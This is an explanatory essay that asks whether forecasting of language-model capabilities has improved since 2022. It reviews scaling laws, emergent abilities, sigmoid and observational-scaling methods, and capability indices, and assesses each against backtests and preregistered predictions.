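# Has forecasting of AI capabilities become more reliable since 2022?

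## What a capability forecast is, and where forecasting stood in 2022

A capability forecast is a prediction of what a future AI system will be able to do. Most forecasts concern language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, and most give the score that a model of a certain size, or the best model of a certain year, will reach on some test. Developers want forecasts because a large training run costs so much that they usually get one attempt. Safety researchers and governments want them because they want to know about a dangerous ability before a model has it. By 2022 developers could forecast quite well how accurately a new model would predict text, but they could not say with much confidence which tasks it would be able to do. Researchers have since proposed several methods for predicting this, and it is not obvious how far any of them has succeeded.

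### Loss, compute and scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each prediction, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next, and pretraining loss is the average penalty. A loss of 2, using natural logarithms, means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 14%. A lower loss is better, but it cannot reach zero because even an ideal reader could not fully predict human writing.

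Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated it at about six operations per token for each parameter, or adjustable number in the model. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

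The same team trained models of many sizes, from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, and found that loss fell along a power law. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. Their fitted exponent implies that ten times the compute, used efficiently, cuts it by about 11%. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A scaling law is a fitted formula like this one, relating loss or performance to compute, model size or data. It summarises measurements, and people can use it without understanding what the model is learning.

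Much of the regularity in loss probably comes from averaging. Loss is the average error over an enormous number of small predictions, made on text about many subjects. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) compared loss to a seasonal average, which is easier to predict than the weather on a given day.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote the law in this form:

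loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, and the other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite training. The team estimated the five constants from more than 400 training runs, and the result contradicted Kaplan and colleagues on how to divide compute between model size and training text. Their advice for ten times the compute was to make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text, whereas the new analysis implied that both should grow in equal proportion. For the compute used to train Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, it implied that a model a quarter of the size should be trained on about four times as much text. The team trained that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Loss was therefore regular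 enough to guide an expensive decision, although Kaplan and colleagues had drawn the wrong advice from it, partly because they used one learning-rate schedule for runs of every length.

The Chinchilla formula also extrapolates less far than its reputation suggests. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, refitted it to Hoffmann's data. It described the full dataset well, but its predictions for the highest-compute runs got worse when they withheld those runs, leaving a fifty-fold compute gap between the fitted and withheld data. On a new series of small models, the formula stayed accurate up to about 20 times the compute used in the fit, but deteriorated quickly by the time compute reached 100 times that amount. Their replacement, which models training as a noisy descent on a simple quadratic surface, stayed accurate up to about 1,000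 times. The largest run in that experiment used several thousand times less compute than GPT-3, so the experiment doesn't show whether the longer range holds for frontier models.

### Tasks that jumped, and tasks that got worse

A model's downstream capability is what it can do on tasks once trained. Researchers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Models with lower loss tended to score higher on benchmarks on average, but the link was much looser on particular tasks. In an example from Ganguli and colleagues, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit addition problems right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%, the small Gopher models scored below 30% and the full-sized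 one scored 60%.

Wei, Tay and colleagues named this pattern in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, which in practice means that scores stay near chance up to some scale and are well above chance after it. Two of them sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced benchmark, by hand. Going by their published lists, 58 tasks improved smoothly, 67 were emergent and 45 never rose above chance. The other 40 fitted none of these descriptions, including five on which larger models did worse. A forecast of steady improvement on every task would have been right for fewer than a third of them.

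The most instructive case is probably Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example in the prompt, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault. This was a reasonable suspicion, because scores had not improved as the models grew, but it was wrong. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with about eight times the compute, and it scored above chance.

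The threshold for a given task can also differ between model families. Wei and colleagues counted 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, both larger and trained with more compute, did not. They suspected that better data and details of the architecture explained the difference. Even a forecaster who knew the exact compute at which GPT-3 acquired a skill could therefore have been wrong about the next family of models.

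On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest to find such tasks and gave prizes to 11 of 99 entries. One winning task redefines a familiar symbol, say π as 462, and asks a question that depends on the new meaning. Larger models were more likely to answer using the memorised meaning. Wei, Kim and Tay (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the 11 tasks on models trained with five times more compute. Performance still worsened with scale on four tasks, but it fell and then recovered on six and improved throughout on one. This is worse for forecasting than a steady decline, because even the direction of a trend in small models could mislead. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) still found inverse scaling in recent open model families, on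 between 4% and 11% of the problems in each benchmark it examined.

### How much of the jump came from the ruler

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. Their argument starts from a model that gets each token of an answer right with probability p. If the answer has five tokens and the benchmark gives credit only when all five are right, the score is roughly p^5. Let p rise in equal steps:

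| Chance of getting each token right | Exact answers | Average wrong tokens out of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The middle and right-hand columns describe the same models, but the middle column looks like a sudden ability and the right-hand column looks like steady progress. The calculation assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which is false, but the team found the approximation close enough. Small test sets make the effect stronger, because a model that is right 0.2% of the time will usually score zero on a hundred questions, which looks like total inability.

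The team then tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. The jump disappeared under a metric that counts wrong tokens. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on the original all-or-nothing metric. In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. The arithmetic experiments are better evidence, because the 92% figure means less if most tasks use one of those two metrics anyway.

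Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six emergent tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer kept improving while the score stayed near chance. They also tried metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, are sharply nonlinear. The jumps on multiple-choice tasks are harder to attribute to the metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on MMLU and a second exam benchmark, C-Eval, by the probability they gave to the right option, which is a continuous measure, and still found little improvement until pretraining loss fell below a certain value. The metric explanation therefore seems right for multi-digit arithmetic but incomplete as a general account. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves wrote that nothing in their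 paper rules out emergent abilities.

The dispute over the word "emergent" matters less to forecasters than the difficulty of predicting all-or-nothing outcomes, such as whether a sum is correct or a program runs, which are the outcomes people care about. An underlying quantity that improves smoothly as models grow helps only if someone can measure it in small models and convert it into the score that matters. Wei and colleagues had measured such a quantity and reported that they could not use it to predict where the score would jump.

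### The sigmoid

One way to handle the conversion is to assume a shape for it. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts near a floor, rises and levels off at a ceiling. The simplest version for benchmarks is

score = σ(a + b log10 C), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

C is training compute, a sets where the curve rises, and b sets how steeply it rises. In an equivalent form that is easier to calculate by hand, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same number.

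Suppose a model trained with 10^23 FLOP scores 10% on a benchmark and one trained with 10^24 scores 20%. The odds of a correct answer have risen from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. If they rise by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in compute, the odds at 10^26 FLOP will be 1/4 × 2.25 × 2.25, or about 1.27, which gives a forecast score of 56%. If the second model had scored 25% instead, the odds would have risen from 1/9 to 1/3, a factor of 3, and the same extrapolation would give odds of 3, or a score of 75%. A five-point difference in one measurement therefore changes the forecast by nineteen points. On a hundred-question benchmark, the standard error of a 20% score is four points, so luck in the choice of questions could produce most of that five-point difference.

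More data points reduce this sensitivity, but a test's floor and ceiling reintroduce it. The formula above runs from 0 to 100%, whereas a four-option test has a floor of 25%, and a test with mistakes in its answer key has a ceiling below 100%. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) proposed a more flexible curve that includes both levels and reduces to an ordinary sigmoid for one value of its extra parameter. It extrapolated better than the older power laws on most of the paper's tasks. However, the paper fitted the curves to the first half of each dataset's range and used them to predict the second half, so it tested extrapolation by only a factor of two.

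### Grades of evidence

In-sample fit is how closely a curve matches the data used to draw it, and it is the weakest evidence that the curve can forecast. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues showed why with an image classifier. Power laws with exponents anywhere from −0.24 to −0.40 were nearly identical over the data used for fitting. An exponent of −0.24 fit that data best, but −0.40 best predicted performance on larger amounts of data. Similarly, in Li and Maddison's widest test, the Chinchilla formula had less than a third of their own model's error on the runs used for fitting, but more than three times its error on the runs left out.

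A better check is a holdout test, in which the researcher leaves some existing models out of the fit and compares the curve with their results. But if those models fall between the ones in the fit, the test checks only interpolation. A backtest is a holdout test that fits the curve to earlier models, or ones trained with less compute, and predicts the known results of later models, or ones trained with more. Li and Maddison's experiments with withheld high-compute runs are backtests. A backtest can still be biased because the researcher can know the results while choosing the curve, the benchmark and the models to include, and even an honest person will tend to keep the choices that predict those results well.

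A dated forecast, a prediction published before the result exists, removes that freedom. Chinchilla was close to a dated forecast because the team predicted the better allocation before training the model, but they published the prediction and the result together. Forecasters did publish dated predictions of benchmark scores in 2021 and 2022, and OpenAI reported predicting some of GPT-4's results from smaller models. Dated forecasts take a long time to resolve and there are few of them, so a single success may be luck.

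### What "more reliable" would mean

To show that forecasting has become more reliable, errors must shrink for forecasts that extend equally far ahead, in orders of magnitude of compute or in months, or forecasts must extend further without larger errors. Smaller errors alone are not enough, because on a benchmark where the best models already score 95%, no forecast can be much too high. About eight in ten results should also fall inside a forecaster's 80% ranges, and those ranges should be narrow enough to be useful.

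A method should also beat a naive baseline such as "no change" or "same trend". GPT-3's addition scores provide an example. The 6-billion-parameter model scored under 1%, treated here as 1%, and the 13-billion model scored 8%. (Every GPT-3 model trained on the same number of tokens, so size can stand in for compute.) From these two scores, "no change" predicts 8% for the 175-billion model, a straight line against the logarithm of size predicts about 32%, and the sigmoid predicts 99%. The true figure was 80%, so the sigmoid was by far the closest, although a tight range around 99% would have been wrong. The models below 6 billion parameters all scored under 1%. With only those scores, a forecaster would have had almost no slope to extrapolate, and the sigmoid would have improved little on "no change".

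## The case for scaling laws fit across model families

A developer extrapolating from small models usually has only three to five from one family (models built to the same recipe at different sizes), which is rarely enough to find the steep part of a sigmoid. By 2024 anyone could download and test hundreds of open models, but it was not obvious how to combine their results, because the same training compute produces different levels of ability in different families. BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, used 4.6 times as much training compute as the smallest of Meta's Llama 2 models but scored 31% on MMLU, compared with the Llama model's 44%.

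Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected figures like these for 77 models. They argued that all model families share a few underlying abilities and differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. If so, two models with the same levels of these abilities should do about equally well on a new task, even if one cost five times as much to train. They called the resulting formula an observational scaling law because it can be fit to existing models from many families without training new ones.

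### From benchmark scores to a forecast

The method starts from a table of 77 models' scores on eight standard benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and understanding of several languages. The models came from 21 families and ranged from 70 million to 180 billion parameters. All were base models, which have had pretraining but no instruction tuning.

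The team then reduced the eight columns to three principal components, which are weighted combinations of benchmark scores. The first captures as much of the variation among models as possible, and each later one captures as much as possible of what is left. The first explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the three together explained about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second gives more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming.

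If S stands for a model's values on the three components and C for its training compute, the theory consists of three equations:

score on benchmark i ≈ γ_i · S

S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f

score on target task ≈ σ(β · S + α)

The dots stand for weighted sums. The subscript f marks quantities that differ between families, and it appears only in the second equation. A forecaster who knows S can therefore ignore the family, so all 77 models can share one curve. Within a single family, substituting the second equation into the third gives back the ordinary sigmoid in log compute.

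The team could check the first two equations directly. Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with log compute, with an R² (the share of variation a fit explains) above 0.9. The relation was looser for the other two components. The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because when a table runs from tiny models to huge ones and nearly every score rises with size, the scores will correlate whatever the underlying abilities are. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has since found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Those correlations fit the theory, but they also come from a mixture of weak and strong models.

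The quantity β · S + α has no natural unit, so Ruan and colleagues converted it into compute. A model's Llama-2-equivalent FLOP is the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it on the target task. Within the Llama 2 family, β · S + α is approximately w log C + b, and solving for C gives:

log C_equivalent = (β · S + α − b) / w

For GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, the published coefficients put BLOOM at about 4.4 × 10^22 Llama-2-equivalent FLOP, a ninth of the compute it used. Qwen1.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, comes out at 1.4 × 10^23, more than twice what it used. These figures hold only for GSM8K, because β and α differ for every task. The conversion changes only the horizontal axis of the plots. The forecast derives a target score from benchmark scores and doesn't use compute.

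### Tests on stronger models

In the main test, a backtest, the team fit the curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP) and predicted the performance of the other 30. As a baseline, they fit a sigmoid to training compute alone.

Four of the target tasks came from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. On all four, the components predicted the stronger models' performance much better than compute did, often from models that scored only slightly above chance. The team then varied the cutoff to hold out between 60% and 5% of the models. Total error over that range was much lower with three components than with compute in seven of eight set-ups. This is the best evidence in the paper, and it suggests another reason why abilities had seemed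 to emerge. A steep sigmoid looks like a jump when only five models are spread over many orders of magnitude, because it takes dozens of models to show the curve.

The results call for caution, partly because the held-out models had some influence on the method. The team chose three components partly because three gave the best results in most of the experiments. The fitted weights are also hard to interpret as a measure of what a task requires. In the equation for three-digit subtraction, XWinograd, a multilingual test of what a pronoun refers to, has the largest weight, while Winogrande, an English test of the same skill, has a sizeable negative weight. The regression seems to have found whatever correlations happened to separate these models, and they may not hold in later ones.

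The forecast failed most clearly on a task that involves transcribing text into the phonetic alphabet, where it beat the compute baseline but did not follow the true trend. Ruan and colleagues suspected that their eight benchmarks did not cover the skills involved. Such failures should be expected, because the method can forecast a task only if the input benchmarks measure the abilities that the task needs. The advantage over compute also shrank on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Compute alone gave reasonable forecasts there, possibly because averaging over many tasks cancels much of the noise.

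The results on agents attracted more attention than the evidence justifies. An agent benchmark tests whether a model can carry out a task over many steps, for example by using a computer. The team predicted results on two of them, AgentBench and AgentBoard, from ordinary question-and-answer scores. They held out the top tenth of the models, which meant GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The predictions were close, even though the models used for fitting scored more than ten points lower than the held-out ones. But one or two models is a very small test set, and Claude 2 had no published score on two of the input benchmarks, so the team estimated those statistically. When they held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench instead, the forecasts were somewhat too low.

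A more practical use is forecasting how much a technique will help larger models. With chain-of-thought prompting, a model sees worked examples and writes out its reasoning before it answers. The team fit GSM8K curves with and without this technique. According to the published coefficients, chain-of-thought prompting raises Llama 2 7B's score from about 6% to 17% and Llama 2 70B's from about 17% to 61%. A researcher who tried it only on small models would have seen a modest gain and could have missed how quickly the gain grows with model size. The analysis also requires few models. Twelve well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47, although twelve chosen at random did much worse.

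### The preregistered curves

Ruan and colleagues published their fitted equations in May 2024 and promised to test them on new models four months later. By 1 September they had 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2-72B, which were among the most capable open models at the time. The equations predicted the new models' performance well on the four emergent tasks. The forecasts for GSM8K with ordinary prompting were somewhat off, but they followed the general trend and were still better than forecasts based on compute.

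This is stronger evidence than the backtests, but some of the tasks were easy to get right. The preregistered equation for three-digit subtraction predicts a score above 99.9% for Llama 2 70B, so it predicts a near-perfect score for any stronger model. The forecast for Llama 2 70B on two-digit multiplication is nearly 90%. The other two tasks left more room for error, with forecasts for the same model of about 43% on unscrambling words and 16% on the Persian questions, so success on those two should count most in the preregistered test.

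The team also tried three harder benchmarks from a newer public leaderboard, and the components again predicted performance better than compute did. But the team fit those curves after the new models had appeared, so this was another backtest.

### Predicting scores from other scores

The main limit of the method is that a forecaster must already have the new model's standard benchmark scores. In May 2024 nobody could have used the curves to predict how well Llama 3.1 405B would answer questions in Persian, because its scores on MMLU and the other inputs did not exist yet. The team had preregistered only conditional predictions, that a model with given scores on the eight benchmarks would get a particular score on the target. In July 2024 they clarified in the paper that the predictions rest on standard benchmark scores and not on training compute.

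The second equation could in principle close the gap by predicting S from a planned compute budget. But its constants are specific to each family, so a forecaster has to estimate them from the few smaller models in that family, which is the problem pooling was supposed to solve. In an appendix to the paper, the team extrapolated from compute within two families, Qwen1.5 and OPT, on two tasks each. For each family, the forecast was accurate on one task and poor on the other.

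The method helps a developer who has finished a training run and wants to know whether an expensive evaluation is worth running, or an outsider studying a model whose training compute is secret. It does not help someone decide whether to start the run. It helps predict results on costly tests from results on cheap ones, but it does little to help predict capability from loss, since loss appears nowhere in the equations.

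The benchmark scores used as inputs can also mislead. Ruan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not allowed for contamination, in which benchmark questions leak into a model's training data. Developers also increasingly train models on material that resembles the tests. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that this can make performance look more predictable while adding differences between older and newer models that are unrelated to scale.

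### Forecasting a model before training it

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, set out to predict a large model that nobody has trained yet. They kept the idea of a few shared abilities, which they call skills, but made each skill a function of model size N and training tokens D:

skill_k = a_fk + b_k1 log N + b_k2 log D + b_k3 (log N)(log D)

A weighted sum of the skills then goes through an S-shaped curve that rises from each benchmark's chance level. Model families share the same slopes and differ only in the starting level a_fk. One small model is therefore enough to estimate a new family's starting level, and the rest of the forecast comes from slopes estimated on other families.

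Sharing constants in this way also leaves less room for overfitting. With 12 benchmarks, three skills and 30 families, Sloth has 159 constants to estimate, while a compute-based sigmoid with a separate starting level for each family and benchmark has 396. The last term of the equation lets the benefit of a larger model depend on the amount of training text. This might matter because scores on two hard benchmarks barely rose with model size in the Pythia family, which was trained on little text, but rose steeply in Qwen2, which was trained on far more.

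To test Sloth, the team took one family at a time and predicted the scores of its larger models, using only the smallest model's scores from that family. Across 12 benchmarks, Sloth often had lower errors than the alternatives, which included a single compute curve for all families and a method that predicted Ruan and colleagues' components from compute. In a separate test, the team left out Llama 3 70B, predicted its skills, and used those predictions to forecast its score on a programming benchmark. The forecast was reasonably accurate for both the base and instruction-tuned versions.

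This test is closer to the decision a developer faces than anything in the original paper. But the fit still included large models from other families when the larger models in the test family were hidden, so the test mostly measures how well patterns from some families apply to another. Predicting the first model beyond the range of all existing ones is harder, and Maia Polo and colleagues warn that the flexible curve in their best version is not guaranteed to work on models very different from those in the data. In most cases, their method also requires at least one trained model from the family being predicted.

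The team used Sloth's slopes to calculate the best division of compute between model size and training text for each skill, and the results suggest that the slopes deserve some suspicion. For reasoning, as the budget grows from 10^21 to about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, the recommended model grows from under 1 billion parameters to 31 billion, while the training text stays at 180 billion tokens, the lowest value the calculation allows. Hoffmann and colleagues had found by controlled experiment that model size and training text should grow together to minimise loss. Reasoning might follow a different rule, but it seems more likely that the equation reflects how developers happened to train the available models. A formula like this can predict well within the range of existing practice and still be a poor guide to changing it.

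Among the other successors, *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also models family differences and the correlations between benchmarks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* goes back to using compute as the predictor and fits sigmoid boundaries to the scores that models reach with a given compute budget.

### One scale for all benchmarks

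Benchmarks wear out. A test that separates the models of one year is often too easy for those of the next, which makes it hard to follow any trend for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by giving every model a capability C_m and every benchmark a difficulty D_b on the same scale:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is a model's capability, not its compute. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and α_b sets how quickly the score changes around that point. Educational testers use nearly the same formula to compare students who sat different exams. Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmarks, as long as other models link them. The team fit the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The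 fit uses neither compute nor release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

Describing capability with one number simplifies more than using three components, and the team say the assumption is false. Still, the equation explained about 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, though this is in-sample fit. The errors formed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the equation implied on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software, and several Claude models did worse on a test of identifying where photographs were taken. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. One number is therefore probably good enough for comparing generations of models, but it will miss much of the difference between rival models released in the same month.

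The scale also tracked time horizon, a measure that the team had not used to build it. A model's time horizon is the time people take to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. Ho and colleagues fit a line from capability to the logarithm of time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, then tested it on the rest, where the R² was 0.85. The median R² for individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62, so pooling benchmarks seems to give a better predictor than picking one.

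Capability at the frontier had risen by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This rate stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 when the team left out random sets of benchmarks. Extending the trend gave a forecast of about 4.4 units by October 2028, up from 2.65 for GPT-5. The team converted this forecast into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval is wide because the conversion is exponential, so an error of 0.2 units doubles or halves the time horizon. The interval also probably leaves out the largest source of error, a change in the trend.

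The paper includes one backtest of that risk. A line fit to data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year. The team chose that date as about the worst moment to make a forecast, because OpenAI released its first reasoning models that month. Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before answering, and every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was one of them. Using the whole series, the team put the change somewhat earlier, in April 2024, when progress nearly doubled from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Over three years, that difference adds up to a full unit, or about a fortyfold difference in time horizon. In simulations, their method for detecting such changes usually detected a doubling within three months, but it also raised a false alarm 38% of the time when nothing had changed.

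Epoch AI, where three of the paper's five authors worked, now publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A forecaster can project the index forward by release date and convert the result back into a benchmark score, though the same gain in the index raises scores more on some benchmarks than on others. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a rise from 140 to 150 points lifts the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. A small error in the projected index can therefore produce a large error in the predicted score on a benchmark where scores rise quickly with the index.

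The index also makes it easier to see how far off a forecast would have been if it had missed the shift to reasoning models. Epoch AI reports that the index's frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The best non-reasoning model that September, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored about 133. A line rising from there at 6 points a year would have reached 143 by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162. That forecast would have been about 20 points too low, an error as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

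## The case for sigmoid fits of scores against compute

Before a training run starts, the developer knows the new model's compute budget but has no benchmark scores for the model. The simplest way to forecast its score is to fit one sigmoid to existing models' scores and compute, then read off the value at the planned budget.

Owen (2024) forecast benchmark scores directly from compute. According to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Owen found that performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Developers often train a small model on much more text than Hoffmann and colleagues' formula recommends. The small model is cheaper to run, but the extra training lowers its loss less than the same compute would have in a larger model. Owen therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest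 amount that, according to the formula, could have reached the same loss.

Forecasts of this kind should be more accurate for an average of many tasks than for a single task, because some of the errors cancel. If the forecasts for 25 tasks are each off by about 15 points and the errors are independent, the forecast of the average will typically be off by about 3 points. The errors do not cancel when they have a common cause, such as a new training technique that raises every score.

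### Compute against the calendar

Pimpale and colleagues compared compute with release date as a basis for forecasting benchmark scores. They took 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks, and divided them by release date into four groups. They predicted each group after the first using curves fit to all the earlier groups. They counted errors only on frontier models, meaning those that no model trained with less compute (or, for the date-based curves, no earlier model) had beaten.

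The sigmoid in compute had a typical error of 11.9 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a sigmoid in release date. With so few frontier models, that difference is too small to mean much. The best of the six methods used release date to predict the first principal component of the benchmark scores, then used that component to predict the target score. Its error was 8.2 points, and replacing the date with compute raised it to 10.5.

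Compute predicted scores better than release date when the team tested the sigmoids on all the models, with an error of 10.2 points compared with 14.6. This is probably because developers release tiny models and huge ones in the same month, so models with the same date can differ greatly in size. At the frontier, nearly every model is large for its time, and the date also reflects improvements in training technique. Compute therefore seems more useful for predicting what a model of a given size can do than for predicting how good next year's best model will be.

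### A boundary instead of an average

Models with identical pretraining compute can get very different scores. Thousands of people post-train open base models and upload the results, and many of these versions are poor. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, by Zhang, Jin, Syrgkanis and Kakade, therefore estimates a capability boundary, defined as the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed at a given level of pretraining compute.

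They chose this boundary over the highest score because a maximum tends to rise with the number of attempts, even if methods don't improve. A single suspicious model can also set the maximum. One version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard and 48% on a set of difficult mathematics problems. The next-best models built on the same base scored 36% and 8%.

The boundary is a sigmoid with an adjustable floor and ceiling:

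boundary = y0 + L · σ(a + b log10 C)

Here y0 is the floor, L is the height of the rise, and b cannot be negative, so the curve never falls as compute grows. The team used quantile regression to make the curve follow the top scores rather than the middle, where an ordinary fit would run. The penalty is 0.98 for each point a model scores above the curve and 0.02 for each point it scores below, and the average of these penalties is called the pinball loss. Raising the curve slightly reduces the total penalty by 0.98 per point for every model above it and adds 0.02 per point for every model below. The two effects balance when 49 models lie below the curve for each one above, which leaves 2% above it.

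Fitted to the whole leaderboard, the curves give these boundaries for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 82.8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning tasks | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning across many subjects | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in a competition mathematics set | 53.9% |
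| MuSR | Reasoning over long stories | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% |

One argument for this approach is that compute predicted the best post-trained scores better than it predicted base models' scores. Larger base models often did worse than smaller ones, whereas the best post-trained scores rose much more consistently with compute. A base model's score partly reflects whether it can follow a test's format, which post-training can teach. Some of the difference may also come from comparing individual models with the best of a large group, because one bad training recipe has less effect on a group's best score.

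### Four periods and three tests

The team divided the leaderboard into models from before July 2024 and from each of the next three quarters, ending in March 2025. They fit a curve to one period and checked it against the next, which gave three tests per benchmark. Their main measure was coverage error, the percentage of new models on or below the old curve minus the intended 98%. If models improve at a given level of compute, more than 2% of them will exceed the curve and the coverage error will be negative.

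On BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, coverage error stayed within 2 points in every test. The boundary for MATH Level 5 kept moving up, and the curve fit to the first period was clearly too low for the second. IFEval had the same problem to a lesser degree. Post-training raised scores most on these two benchmarks, which may explain why their boundaries moved. Pretraining compute does not reflect improvements in post-training, so a curve based on it will be too low wherever those improvements raise scores.

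A coverage error within 2 points is weak evidence for the sigmoid, because a useless forecast can also score well on this measure. An error of −2 points means that 4% of new models beat a curve that only 2% should beat. The error can never exceed +2 points, because no more than 100% of models can fall below the curve. A forecaster who set the boundary at a score of 100% for every model and benchmark would therefore have a calibration error (the average size of the coverage error) of 2.0%. The sigmoid's was 2.2%, compared with 3.6% for a baseline with a single boundary for all levels of compute, which shows that compute provides some information.

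Pinball loss is more informative because it also penalises a curve for being far too high. On new models, the sigmoid's pinball loss was 21% lower than that of the baseline that ignores compute. But a step function, which uses a separate constant for each band of compute, came within 2% of the sigmoid, so the S-shape itself added almost nothing to the gain from using compute.

The curve's shape matters mainly for extrapolation, which the team deliberately left out of these tests. They checked each curve only at levels of compute that appeared in both periods. On four benchmarks, the relation between compute and top scores was fairly stable from one quarter to the next, but the tests do not show whether a curve fit to small models can predict larger ones.

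The thousands of models also provide less evidence about compute than their number suggests, because all models built on the same base have the same pretraining compute. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B account for 299 of the 436 models in the paper's list of first-period models whose base had at least ten versions. Both had dozens more versions in the second period. The first test largely measured whether people who post-trained these two models in the summer of 2024 did better than people who had done so in the spring.

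### After the leaderboard closed

The leaderboard stopped accepting models in March 2025. To extend the test, the team ran about 2,400 more open models, released from April 2024 to March 2026, through the same benchmarks. Some belonged to families that did not exist when the leaderboard closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The old boundaries remained above nearly all the best new scores on five of the six benchmarks. The exception was again MATH Level 5, on which several models from new families scored well above the boundary. Most of that improvement came at the high end of compute, where forecasts matter most to a frontier developer.

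This is the best evidence for the method, since some of the models appeared a year after the last ones used in the fit. But the test is easier to pass because a boundary that is too high will still be above the new scores, and because many of the new models were built on old base models. Of the 1,346 new models that the paper breaks down by base model, only 171 use the newer Qwen3, Gemma 3 or SmolLM3. A new version of an old base model cannot benefit from better pretraining methods, so its score provides little evidence about whether those methods have moved the boundary.

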